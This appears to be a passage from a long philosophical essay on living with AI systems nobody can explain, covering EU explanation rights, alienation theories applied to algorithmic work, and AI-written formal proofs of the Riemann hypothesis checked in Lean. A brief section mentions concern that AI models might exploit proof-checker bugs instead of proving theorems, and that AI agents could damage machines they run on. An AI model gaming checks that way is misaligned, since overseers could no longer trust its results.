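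The EU Court of Justice largely settled this on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in this position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

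The Court would reject the first of Ana's letters and might accept something like the second, though "how far" could require more than one counterfactual. Because the Court insists on an explanation of what the company actually did, it should also reject an approximation that the network did not follow. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court decided in December 2023 that a score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore cannot easily escape these duties by having an officer sign whatever the network proposes.

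The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring but not fraud detection. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, and to supply instructions that cover their accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand what it can and cannot do, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives an affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right can apply even if a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide one.

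The high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For AI inside products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope.

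It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not among the requirements for high-risk systems, so if the delay is read narrowly, it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that it has no effect until the rules defining them apply. For now, the GDPR is Ana's safer basis for a claim.

| Provision | Whom it serves | Understanding it protects | Applies |
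| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 15 | Affected person | Mainly behavioural: how her data influenced the result | Since May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Affected person | Justificatory, but indirectly: a human must hear her objections | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 13 | Organisation using the system | Behavioural: accuracy, limits and how to read the output | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
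| AI Act Article 14 | Supervisor | Behavioural: what the system can do and when to overrule it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Affected person | Partly justificatory: the main elements of the decision | Arguably since August 2026 |

None of these provisions requires anyone to understand a network's internal steps. The more serious gap for Ana is between the two GDPR articles. Article 22 lets her contest a refusal, and Buijsman points out that people can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning. But a bank may be able to satisfy Article 15 by telling her that €6,000 more would have been enough, which gives her no reasoning to dispute.

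## How living with systems one cannot understand could alienate people

Ana needed an explanation so that she could correct a mistake, get the loan next time or dispute the refusal. If banks and public offices never made mistakes and always treated people fairly, she would not need it for any of these purposes. In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Vredenburgh asks whether anything would still be missing. She imagines an unjust society in which a reliable oracle announces that justice will arrive within five years. It arrives as a central algorithm that distributes benefits and burdens and administers the laws. The algorithm is too complex for anyone but an oracle to understand, so people know that their society is just but not why. Vredenburgh thinks many readers will still find this society objectionable.

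That intuition supports premise 5, the claim that it is bad in itself for people to live under processes that nobody can follow. But an intuition about an imaginary society is weak support, and theories of alienation try to explain what exactly is bad. The *Alienation* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes alienation as a problematic separation between a self and something else that belong together. An architect who has given her life to architecture may well be alienated from it if she stops caring about it, but her indifference to the constitutional ties between Niue and New Zealand is not alienation, because she and those ties do not belong together.

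In *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity*, Pablo Gilabert separates describing such a split from judging it to be bad. Anyone who defends premise 5 must therefore not only point out that people cannot follow an AI system, but also explain why people and the system belong together closely enough for the separation to harm them.

### Marx's four forms

In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx describes four ways in which a worker is alienated. First, he is alienated from the product, which he makes but someone else owns, and the more he makes, the more powerful the capital that employs him becomes. Second, he is alienated from the work itself, which he does under someone else's command and only because he has to, so he feels at home only when he is not working.

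The third form is estrangement from what makes people human, which Marx thought was free, conscious activity. A beaver builds the dam it needs, but people also make things they do not need, and make them beautiful. Wage labour turns this ability into a mere means of staying alive. The fourth form, estrangement from other people, follows from the other three, because workers come to see one another and their employers only through this kind of work.

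| Alienated from | Cause, according to Marx | What understanding could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product | Someone else owns it | Nothing about who owns it |
| The work | Someone else commands it | The worker may see the point of a task, but still has to do it |
| Human abilities | Work is only a means to a wage | Something, since nobody can work consciously without knowing what the work is |
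| Other people | They meet as rivals, or as owner and worker | Workers may discover that they have the same problem |

In Marx's account, alienation depends mostly on power and ownership. He considers whether the alien power over the worker could be the gods or nature, and answers that "only man himself can be this alien power over man". Marx would therefore ask who owned an algorithm that set the worker's wages.

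Ignorance still matters in his account because it can hide who has the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "fetishism" for cases where something people made seems to become independent and rule them. People talk about "market forces", for instance, as if they were weather. A manager who says the algorithm cut a worker's hours talks in much the same way. An explanation could show the worker that the company chose the algorithm's goal, but it would not give her the hours back.

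### Jaeggi on making a life one's own

Many philosophers reject Marx's account of alienation because it depends on a human essence from which people can become estranged. Rahel Jaeggi tried to define alienation without assuming such an essence in her book *Alienation*, published in German in 2005. She calls it a "relation of relationlessness". An alienated person still has her job, role or marriage, but fails to make it her own. To do so, she would have to know her way around it, have some influence on it and be able to identify with what she does in it.

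One of Jaeggi's examples is a young academic who takes his first job, marries partly for tax reasons, has a child and moves to the suburbs because large flats in the city are expensive. Each step made sense and he understands why he took it, yet he comes to feel that his life is running by itself. So a person can understand how each part of their life came about and still be alienated from the whole.

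In Marx's account, the worker loses something that was his because he made it. For Jaeggi, a person can also be alienated from something that was foreign to her from the start, and the question is whether she can make it her own now. Jaeggi's account fits AI better, because nobody designed the weights of a neural network and almost none of the people who live with it took part in training it.

On her account, people need both understanding and power to make something their own. A nurse has not made her rota her own if she knows exactly how the hospital draws it up but has no say in it, or if she can vote on it but cannot tell what her vote will do. This approach risks making alienation look like the nurse's own failure. But some rotas leave nothing for anyone to make their own, however hard they try, and the hospital is at fault for those.

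### Simondon and the ignorance of machines

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon argued in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) that the greatest cause of alienation in the modern world is ignorance of the machine's nature. He wrote that this is "not an alienation caused by the machine" (translation quoted in Benabdallah and Peek, *Technical Mentality*, 2024).

The introduction to Simondon's book, published in Spanish as *El modo de existencia de los objetos técnicos* (2018), compares educated people's attitude to machines with xenophobia. They treat machines as merely useful matter, yet they worry that machines will rise up against humanity, though they would never attribute good or bad intentions to a figure in a painting. Others worship machines and hope to rule through them. Simondon thinks all these attitudes come from not knowing how machines work.

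Owning or using a machine does not remove this ignorance. Someone who repeats the same movements at one machine all day stops noticing how it functions, and its owner judges it by its price and output. Fritz (2021), in *Alienation Beyond the Human*, quotes Simondon's conclusion that collective ownership of the means of production "cannot achieve a reduction of alienation on its own". Barthelemy (2012), in *Glossary Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, provides a little evidence for this, reporting that Georges Friedmann found the same alienation in communist countries at around that time. But workers in state factories did not run them either, so this finding fits Simondon's view no better than the view that powerlessness alienates people.

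His remedy is a "technical culture". Schools would teach the basic patterns of how machines work, as they teach literature, so that a child would know what self-regulation and positive feedback are, just as she knows mathematical theorems. Machines would also have to be "open", so that people could repair, adjust and extend them. Benabdallah and Peek give the example of a bicycle hub, whose worn bearings a rider can replace without touching the frame. People would then work among machines as a conductor works among musicians, whom he can lead only because he feels the music as intensely as they do.

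Using machines would not by itself produce this culture. In the 2017 English translation of the book, Simondon writes that dealing with one machine, or even several, is no better than dealing with a few foreigners, which tends to produce blind hostility or blind enthusiasm. If he is right, people could talk to a chatbot every day for years and still learn very little about AI.

### A technical culture for machines that nobody can explain

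Part of Simondon's remedy carries over easily to AI. Training is a feedback process, and a fourteen-year-old could learn how it works from a network of three neurons. A pupil who had learned this would be less likely to mistake a chatbot for an oracle or a demon.

Simondon wanted people to know how a machine functions, as well as how someone produced it. He admired machines whose parts do several jobs at once. *Openness and Closure* (Morato, Viana and Reigeluth, 2025) describes one of his favourite examples, the Guimbal turbine. The water that drives this turbine also cools the generator, and the oil lubricates the generator, conducts heat and helps to seal the machine. Many neurons in a neural network seem to do several jobs too. An engineer can explain what the oil does, but nobody can list the jobs of most neurons in a large network, so schools cannot teach them.

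Morato and colleagues conclude that explainable AI would only partly reduce alienation. They imagine a credit system that shows applicants which data it used, where the data came from and how it weighed them, and lets applicants try out changes. An applicant might then negotiate with the bank or join others to demand a different rule. But Simondon's technical culture requires people to be able to modify the system. Most explanation methods don't allow this, and companies actively try to stop users from "gaming the system". A simplified explanation can also give people a false sense of control.

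They suggest that a system could report where its data centre is, how much energy an answer took and how many workers trained it. A company could disclose all of this even about a network it can't explain. The disclosure would remind users that people made the network, but it wouldn't help them understand why the network gave a particular answer.

People can also be free to modify a system without understanding it, which Simondon did not foresee. A hobbyist can download a model whose weights are public, train it further on her own examples and change how it behaves, without being able to explain the old version or the new one. She is no longer a passive consumer, and that may matter a good deal. Still, she is more like a dog breeder than a cyclist who replaces a bearing and understands what it does.

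Simondon gives no measurements to support the word "greatest", and counterexamples are easy to think of. A taxi driver who can take her engine apart may still feel deeply alienated from a job in which someone else decides her hours and pay. *Overcoming Simondonian Alienation* (2022) credits Simondon with a real contribution to understanding how machines work inside, but similarly objects that he underrates the political and economic causes of alienation, which also shape the machines themselves. For example, a delivery company may hide its app's pay rule because it profits from doing so, and lessons in feedback would not reveal the rule.

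### Why explanations could matter apart from their uses

Vredenburgh's argument starts from institutions instead of machines. She takes from Hegel the idea that people are fully free only if they can feel at home in their social world and are right to feel that way.

1. People cannot help taking a practical orientation toward the institutions that shape their lives, a considered stance such as endorsing them, resisting them or working within them.
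2. A good orientation fits what the institution is really like, morally speaking, and the person holds it for reasons, not by luck or habit.
3. To hold it in this way, she must understand what makes the institution just or unjust.
4. An explanation of this is therefore part of a good orientation, and valuable for more than its uses.
5. Institutions that systematically keep such explanations from people alienate them, even if the institutions are just.
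6. Workplaces that use AI tend to keep these explanations from workers.
7. So they tend to alienate workers.

Vredenburgh asks only that explanations be available, which is close to what people expect of a car. Employers do not have to make every worker understand these systems. That would be too expensive, and people are entitled to spend their time on other things.

To support the second step, she compares institutions with friends. If someone only pretends to be your friend for personal gain, it is better to know than to be happily deceived. This example is convincing, but it only shows that false beliefs are bad, whereas the people in the oracle's society correctly believe, on excellent authority, that their society is just.

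Vredenburgh's argument about social roles supports the third step better. No job description covers every situation, so a teacher has to fill the gaps with her own sense of what school is for. If she knows only that the school system is just, she cannot do this. This is a good reason to want an explanation, but one could object that the explanation is then valuable because it is useful for teaching well, while step 4 concerns a value beyond usefulness. Vredenburgh would answer that acting from an understanding of one's role is part of being free in it. Readers who do not share her Hegelian idea of freedom may not be persuaded.

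### Three ways in which work becomes opaque

Vredenburgh names three ways in which AI hides what a workplace is like. She worries least about technical opacity, the kind that interpretability researchers work on. If nobody should have to pay for release before trial, a defendant can know that the bail system is wrong without knowing how an algorithm set a particular sum. It often helps to know the rules that connect inputs with outputs. In notices from Indiana's automated welfare system, "failure to cooperate" could mean any error in the paperwork, and denials doubled to more than a million in three years. Anyone who knows that rule can see what the system does to poor people without reading its code.

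This seems to conflict with the oracle's society, where technical opacity was the whole problem. The two are consistent if condemning an institution takes less knowledge than endorsing it. People can condemn a system for its bad aim alone, but to endorse a system with a good aim, they also need to know that it pursues that aim justly. Technical opacity would then do little to protect bad institutions from criticism, but it would make it hard for anyone to endorse good ones for the right reasons.

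Isolation worries her more. She describes Ayesha, a worker in Hyderabad who does small paid tasks through an online platform. When Uber's software cannot match a driver's selfie with his identity photo, perhaps because he has shaved off his beard, Ayesha gets the two pictures and judges whether they show the same man. Other workers label images without knowing that they are building a database, let alone what it is for. Most have no colleagues or manager to ask, though Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri found that such workers share tips and warn one another about untrustworthy platforms, sometimes at a cost to their own earnings.

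The third way is control, by which Vredenburgh means managers' control over workers and workers' loss of control over their conditions. An AI system needs a measurable target, and that target can replace the purpose it was chosen to serve. Suppose a company wants loyal staff and trains a hiring model to predict who will stay for five years. Being a good employee there may gradually come to mean staying for five years. Universities did something similar without AI when they built sports facilities to climb in a ranking that counted such facilities.

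Managers can also steer people without giving orders. Vredenburgh reports that Uber hid the destination and fare until a driver had accepted a ride, sent misleading messages about high demand and awarded meaningless badges. A driver may not notice such nudges, and if she does, she has nobody to ask about them, whereas she could ask a manager to explain an order, even if the manager might refuse.

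If this ranking is right, the argument about alienation depends much less on premise 2 than it first seemed to. Even if researchers learned to interpret every neuron in Uber's models, drivers would still see only what Uber chose to show them.

Vredenburgh also acknowledges that transparency cannot make it rational to identify with a job that has a bad purpose or none. Shop workers whose software sets their shifts the night before, whether or not they can find childcare, need a different schedule more than an explanation of the software. She still thinks explanation matters in bad jobs, partly because workers who see how a system shapes their lives may realise that others are in the same position and act together.

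### A courier's pay and shifts

An invented case can separate understanding from power. Marta delivers meals by bicycle. For each trip, an app pays her

(€2 + €0.70 × kilometres) × demand factor

and the demand factor varies between 0.8 and 1.4. The app also counts how many of the last 100 offers each courier accepted. Those who accepted at least 90 choose their shifts on Monday, and everyone else chooses on Tuesday, when the well-paid Friday evenings have gone. Marta has accepted 88. Nine of the 12 orders she refused would have taken her over a bridge without a cycle lane.

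First, suppose she knows none of this and has no say in it. She gets €4.10 for a three-kilometre trip one week and €3.28 for the same trip the next, and she loses her Friday evening shifts. She wonders whether a customer complained or whether the app dislikes her. To be safe, she starts accepting every trip, including those over the bridge.

Now the company publishes the rule but refuses to discuss it. Marta can see that two more acceptances would have saved her Fridays. She can decide whether her Fridays are worth crossing the bridge, and object that the rule counts caution as unreliability. In Vredenburgh's terms, she has an explanation that undermines the institution, and she may be angrier than before.

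In a third version, the couriers own the company and vote on how it pays them, but a neural network sets fees and shifts. They vote to make it favour short trips. Average pay rises by 5%, but couriers in Marta's district lose half their Friday evenings, and the developer cannot say why. The couriers can vote for another change or scrap the network, but they cannot tell which change would help.

Finally, the couriers own the company and use the simple rule. They agree that refusing the bridge should not count. Marta's acceptance rate is then 88 of 91 offers, or nearly 97%, and she gets her Fridays back.

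| | Marta cannot change the rule | Marta can change the rule, with the other couriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She does not understand it | Alienated according to Marx, Jaeggi and Vredenburgh | Marx's complaint about owners mostly disappears; Jaeggi's and Vredenburgh's remain |
| She understands it | Vredenburgh's complaint mostly disappears; Marx's and Jaeggi's remain | Little left to complain of except the rain |

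Premise 5 holds only if the two cells on the left differ. To isolate that difference, suppose Marta would ride the same routes and earn the same money in both. If she understands the rule, she can at least resent the company instead of doubting herself. That seems a real gain, but she would probably give it up for the power to change the rule, and she would be right to do so.

In practice, understanding and power tend to bring each other about. Couriers who own the company can order a simpler rule, and couriers who know the rule can organise against it. The table is therefore not a reason to abandon campaigns for transparency in favour of campaigns for power.

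For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues worked with British Uber drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing. Pay fell, Uber's share rose, drivers waited longer for jobs, and both pay and job allocation became harder to predict. These findings fit Vredenburgh's ranking well, but because the drivers lost money and predictability together, we cannot tell from the figures how much either loss mattered to them. The drivers learned what had happened by pooling their records. They did not need access to Uber's code, but no driver could have learned this alone.

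European law treats understanding and power differently. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to tell people, including self-employed couriers, which automated systems manage them and what the main criteria are. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before major changes to these systems, but that duty covers only employees and does not give the representatives a veto. A self-employed courier like Marta would therefore move from the top left of the table to the bottom left.

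### Contentment with markets and bodies

Hardly anyone can explain how their liver works, and few people are troubled by this. Shoppers likewise use prices, which combine what millions of buyers and sellers know, without knowing what determined them. Weber's streetcar passenger also did not mind not knowing how the streetcar worked. If people can live contentedly with all this, not understanding a system may do them no harm unless something goes wrong.

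The liver is the easier case to answer because nobody set the rules it works by. People have nothing to endorse or oppose, so a practical orientation toward it would be pointless. But someone chose an employer's pay rule and could have chosen a different one.

Markets are a better objection, because they are opaque too, as are ordinary workplaces, which Vredenburgh accepts. One reply is Marx's view that markets do alienate people, whether or not they notice. According to *Reconstructing alienation*, Jaeggi wanted to know whether there can be objective evidence that something is wrong with people's lives when they themselves see nothing wrong. She looks at how people relate to their lives instead of telling them what a good life contains. But if a theory counts people as alienated whether or not they complain, it is hard to see what could refute it.

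One test would be to teach some workers the rule that governs them, leave their pay and powers unchanged, and see whether they judge or do their job differently. If they did neither, Vredenburgh could still say that they had been missing something, but the loss would seem small.

The objection shows at least that premise 5 is too broad. The premise is more plausible if it covers only institutions that people chose to set up, that claim to treat people for good reasons, and that take up a large part of someone's life. A courier's pay system meets these conditions, and perhaps a welfare office does too.

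### Powerlessness and recognition

Marx would say that Marta's real problem is that someone else controls her pay. The case mostly supports him, since the power to change the rule was worth more to her than knowing it. But the couriers who owned an opaque network had power and still could not run their own company as they wished. Using power depends partly on understanding, so the control and alienation branches have some common ground.

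A different objection comes from the philosopher Axel Honneth, who holds that people need recognition from others to respect themselves and value what they do. On this view, what matters most about work is that colleagues, managers and customers see what someone contributes. An app that hands out orders, measures the results and adjusts the pay can leave them almost no occasion to see it. Publishing the rule would not help, because Marta might know exactly how the app calculated her €4.10 even if nobody knew she had ridden through snow to earn it.

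Honneth's theory explains something the others leave out, and it also allows for remedies unrelated to interpretability. Honneth does not think technology dictates how people must organise their work, so on his view companies can use AI to plan routes and still keep dispatchers, team meetings and a room where couriers wait together.

However, recognition doesn't fully replace understanding. Praise means little from a manager who doesn't know what a courier did, and a manager who relies on an opaque score may not know. Giving someone a reason can also be a form of recognition. When a dispatcher rings Marta to explain why her Friday shift went to someone else, he treats her as a person to whom he owes an explanation. An automatic message from the app with the same wording would give her the reason without that recognition.

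## Correct results in mathematics and physics that people do not understand

When an app takes away Marta's Friday shifts, she cannot follow the decision or be sure that it is correct. These two problems are hard to separate in most decisions that AI systems make about people. People can separate them in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof. If an AI system writes a proof too long for anyone to follow and the check succeeds, people know that the theorem is true. Anything they still lack because they cannot follow the proof must be something other than protection against mistakes.

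### What a proof checker guarantees

In a formal proof, every step rests on the axioms of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that people normally have a computer check it, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Its users write both the statement of a theorem and its proof as computer code. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A shared library called Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

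Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how tightly spheres can be packed, took roughly 20 years of work in total and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

The kernel cannot tell whether a statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

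aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

This line looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. For example, if a faulty definition means that no object has a certain property, every theorem about "all objects with this property" is automatically true.

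Some statements take a lot of work to read. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. He also looked at 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

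Kernels can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. People began to worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner has never seen a model try this without being told to. One defence is to run several independent checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its reliability.

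### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum makes sense when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is exactly ½. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out what this would imply for prime numbers. From x = 2,657 onwards, the number of primes up to x would differ from a standard estimate by less than

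√x · ln x / (8π)

For x = 1 trillion, that is about 1.1 million, out of some 37.6 billion primes.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a larger family of functions. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable version. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after working through four questions that Buzzard had posted the week before.

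| Question | What could go wrong | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | A wrong definition could change its meaning | Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | It could contain errors or be incomplete | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that statement? | It could redefine a term and prove something easier | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
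| Is the proof valid? | A false step could slip through a bug in the kernel | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

The answer to the first question is especially reassuring because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have tailored that statement to Claude's argument.

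*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that checks on computers at the University of Waterloo confirmed that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results rest on and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof that also passed. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Their edition for human readers has about 300,000 lines, so the shortest version of a proof isn't the easiest to follow.

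### Control without understanding

These checks are a better counterexample to premise 3, the claim that control requires explanation, than a rider's control of a horse, because riders still sometimes fall off. In the Riemann case, people ruled out errors although they could not explain how Claude's network had produced the proof or, for the most part, why the proof works. These two gaps are separate, since an engineer who knew everything that caused Claude to write a certain line might still not see what that line contributes to the argument.

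Readable proofs can be much less reliable. On the day Alpöge published, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours, several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

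Few other tasks allow this kind of control, because it requires an exact statement of what counts as success. Such a statement is easy to get wrong even for a sorting program. If it requires only that the output be in order, a program that deletes the whole list satisfies it. Nobody knows how to write "this refusal was fair to Ana" as a statement that a kernel could check.

A proof checker also controls only which results people accept, not what an AI system does while producing them, so an AI agent could deliver a correct proof and still damage the machine it worked on. Buzzard opened Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The people who certified the Riemann proof ran their final checks on an exported copy that no malicious code could reach.

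### How much of the Riemann proof people understand

On the day of the release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how well people had "digested" them. The first, about equations for fluids without friction, came with a proof that people can read. The second, about fluids with friction, had a broadly clear strategy but needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

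Mathematicians know roughly where it starts. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a way to put an upper limit on the number of solutions to certain equations, by constructing a function that is zero many times over at every solution. This gave a new proof of a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to being "zero many times over", so Claude used very long chains of operations called theta lifts as a substitute. Alpöge had guided the approach but has not mastered all the mathematics that Claude used. Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026) reports that he also admits that his code is full of rubbish and that the 250,000 pages he had mentioned for a written version were a joke.

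Rubinstein has come closest to a readable account with a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then traces that inequality back to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them. Readers can therefore follow the argument down to these hypotheses, but the guide does not explain why they hold.

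This describes only the first days after the release, so it is too early to call the proof incomprehensible. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. People can inspect the whole proof, unlike the reasons for a network's output, and nobody has shown that they could not eventually follow it.

### An older dispute about four colours

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof reduced all possible maps to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked in more than a thousand hours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, that is, go through it and see that it is right. Nobody could do that with this proof, so in his view people who accepted the theorem had changed what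 they meant by a proof and were relying on a computer run much as physicists rely on an experiment.

He compared this with a story about Simon, a brilliant Martian whose answers always turn out to be right. Human mathematicians eventually accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko mostly worried about whether such trust is justified, and formal proof has largely dealt with that part of the problem. Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. Simon's listeners had to rely on his record, but Lean users can have every step checked by a program independent of the proof's author.

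In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields Medalist William Thurston wrote that the dispute over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. For Thurston, the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and proofs are one means to it.

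William Thurston learned from his own mistake that mathematicians need explanations as well as theorems. As a young man he proved theorem after theorem about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years others were leaving the field. Some thought he would soon leave little to prove, and newcomers found his papers too hard to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and that field grew. Producing many correct results quickly can therefore drive people out of a subject, even when a human does it.

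### Lost understanding, lost credit and lost jobs

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration against using such problems as benchmarks. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. The full text is in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

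The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The proxy worked well for a long time because solving a hard problem required understanding something new, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. AI can now deliver the solution without that process. The medallists also complained that companies rush to announce results and do not properly cite earlier work. They were concerned about students too, who learn by working on problems.

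These complaints are different but easy to confuse. If every AI proof came with an excellent explanation and full credit to the people whose ideas it used, nobody could complain of lost understanding or stolen credit, but a student who needs an unsolved problem to earn a doctorate and a post would be no better off. Thurston's complaint would be just as strong if universities gave all young mathematicians permanent jobs while the proofs stayed unreadable. Only the complaint about understanding bears on premise 5, the claim that it is bad in itself to live under processes nobody can follow.

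Tao (2026) had made that complaint on 3 September, in a post about the Navier–Stokes equations. Engineers and weather forecasters already have a good idea of what their computer models of fluids can do, so an answer to the theoretical question would change little for them. Most of the answer's value would lie in what mathematicians learned while finding it. He feared an AI solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

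The best evidence about jobs is a survey that three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in October 2026. It drew 268 anonymous answers from doctoral students and postdocs at nearly 60 universities. Close to 70% had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Among those who used AI in their research, more than half disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

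The survey spread informally from one department, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. It is also unclear which loss they minded. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected to find it harder to get an academic post, while DeepTech reports that more than three-quarters were losing their drive to do research because AI was moving so fast. The spending fits best with a fear of losing the race to publish. People who pay for a tool they dislike to keep up resemble Marx's worker, who labours because he has to, more than they resemble someone troubled by a proof they cannot read.

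### Mathematicians who welcome the results

Tim Gowers also holds a Fields Medal but did not sign the declaration. He agrees that people learn by working on problems, and Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, tells how he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences of those differences:

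0, 1, 8, 27, 64
1, 7, 19, 37
6, 12, 18
6, 6

The last row is constant, and for nth powers the constant is n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but when he later learned about such sequences at school, he understood them much better. His objection is that mathematicians have different goals. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. He doesn't think either group has the wrong attitude.

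Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He writes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that some human proofs already exceed what any one person can absorb. He thinks understanding is partly a luxury. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but he is right about how individuals use theorems. A number theorist can apply the new limit on prime numbers without knowing why it holds. His comparison with long human proofs is weaker, because different specialists can explain different parts of those proofs. In late November, no group of specialists could yet explain the whole Riemann proof in this way.

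M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, wrote the other response on that page and agrees that understanding is the point. He blames mathematicians for rewarding the number of papers for decades and then objecting when machines became efficient at producing them. Jeremy Avigad, a logician who works on formal proof, finds the profession's reaction generally positive and encouraging in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026). He does not favour everything AI companies do, though, and *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rush to translate all of mathematics into code would probably do lasting damage.

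Mathematicians disagree about how much is lost when a correct result comes without an explanation. The loss mainly affects people whose work aims at understanding, since most people never knew why any deep theorem was true and did not miss knowing. This supports premise 5 only for people whose own activity loses its point when they get the answer without the explanation.

### Designs that physicists could not follow at first

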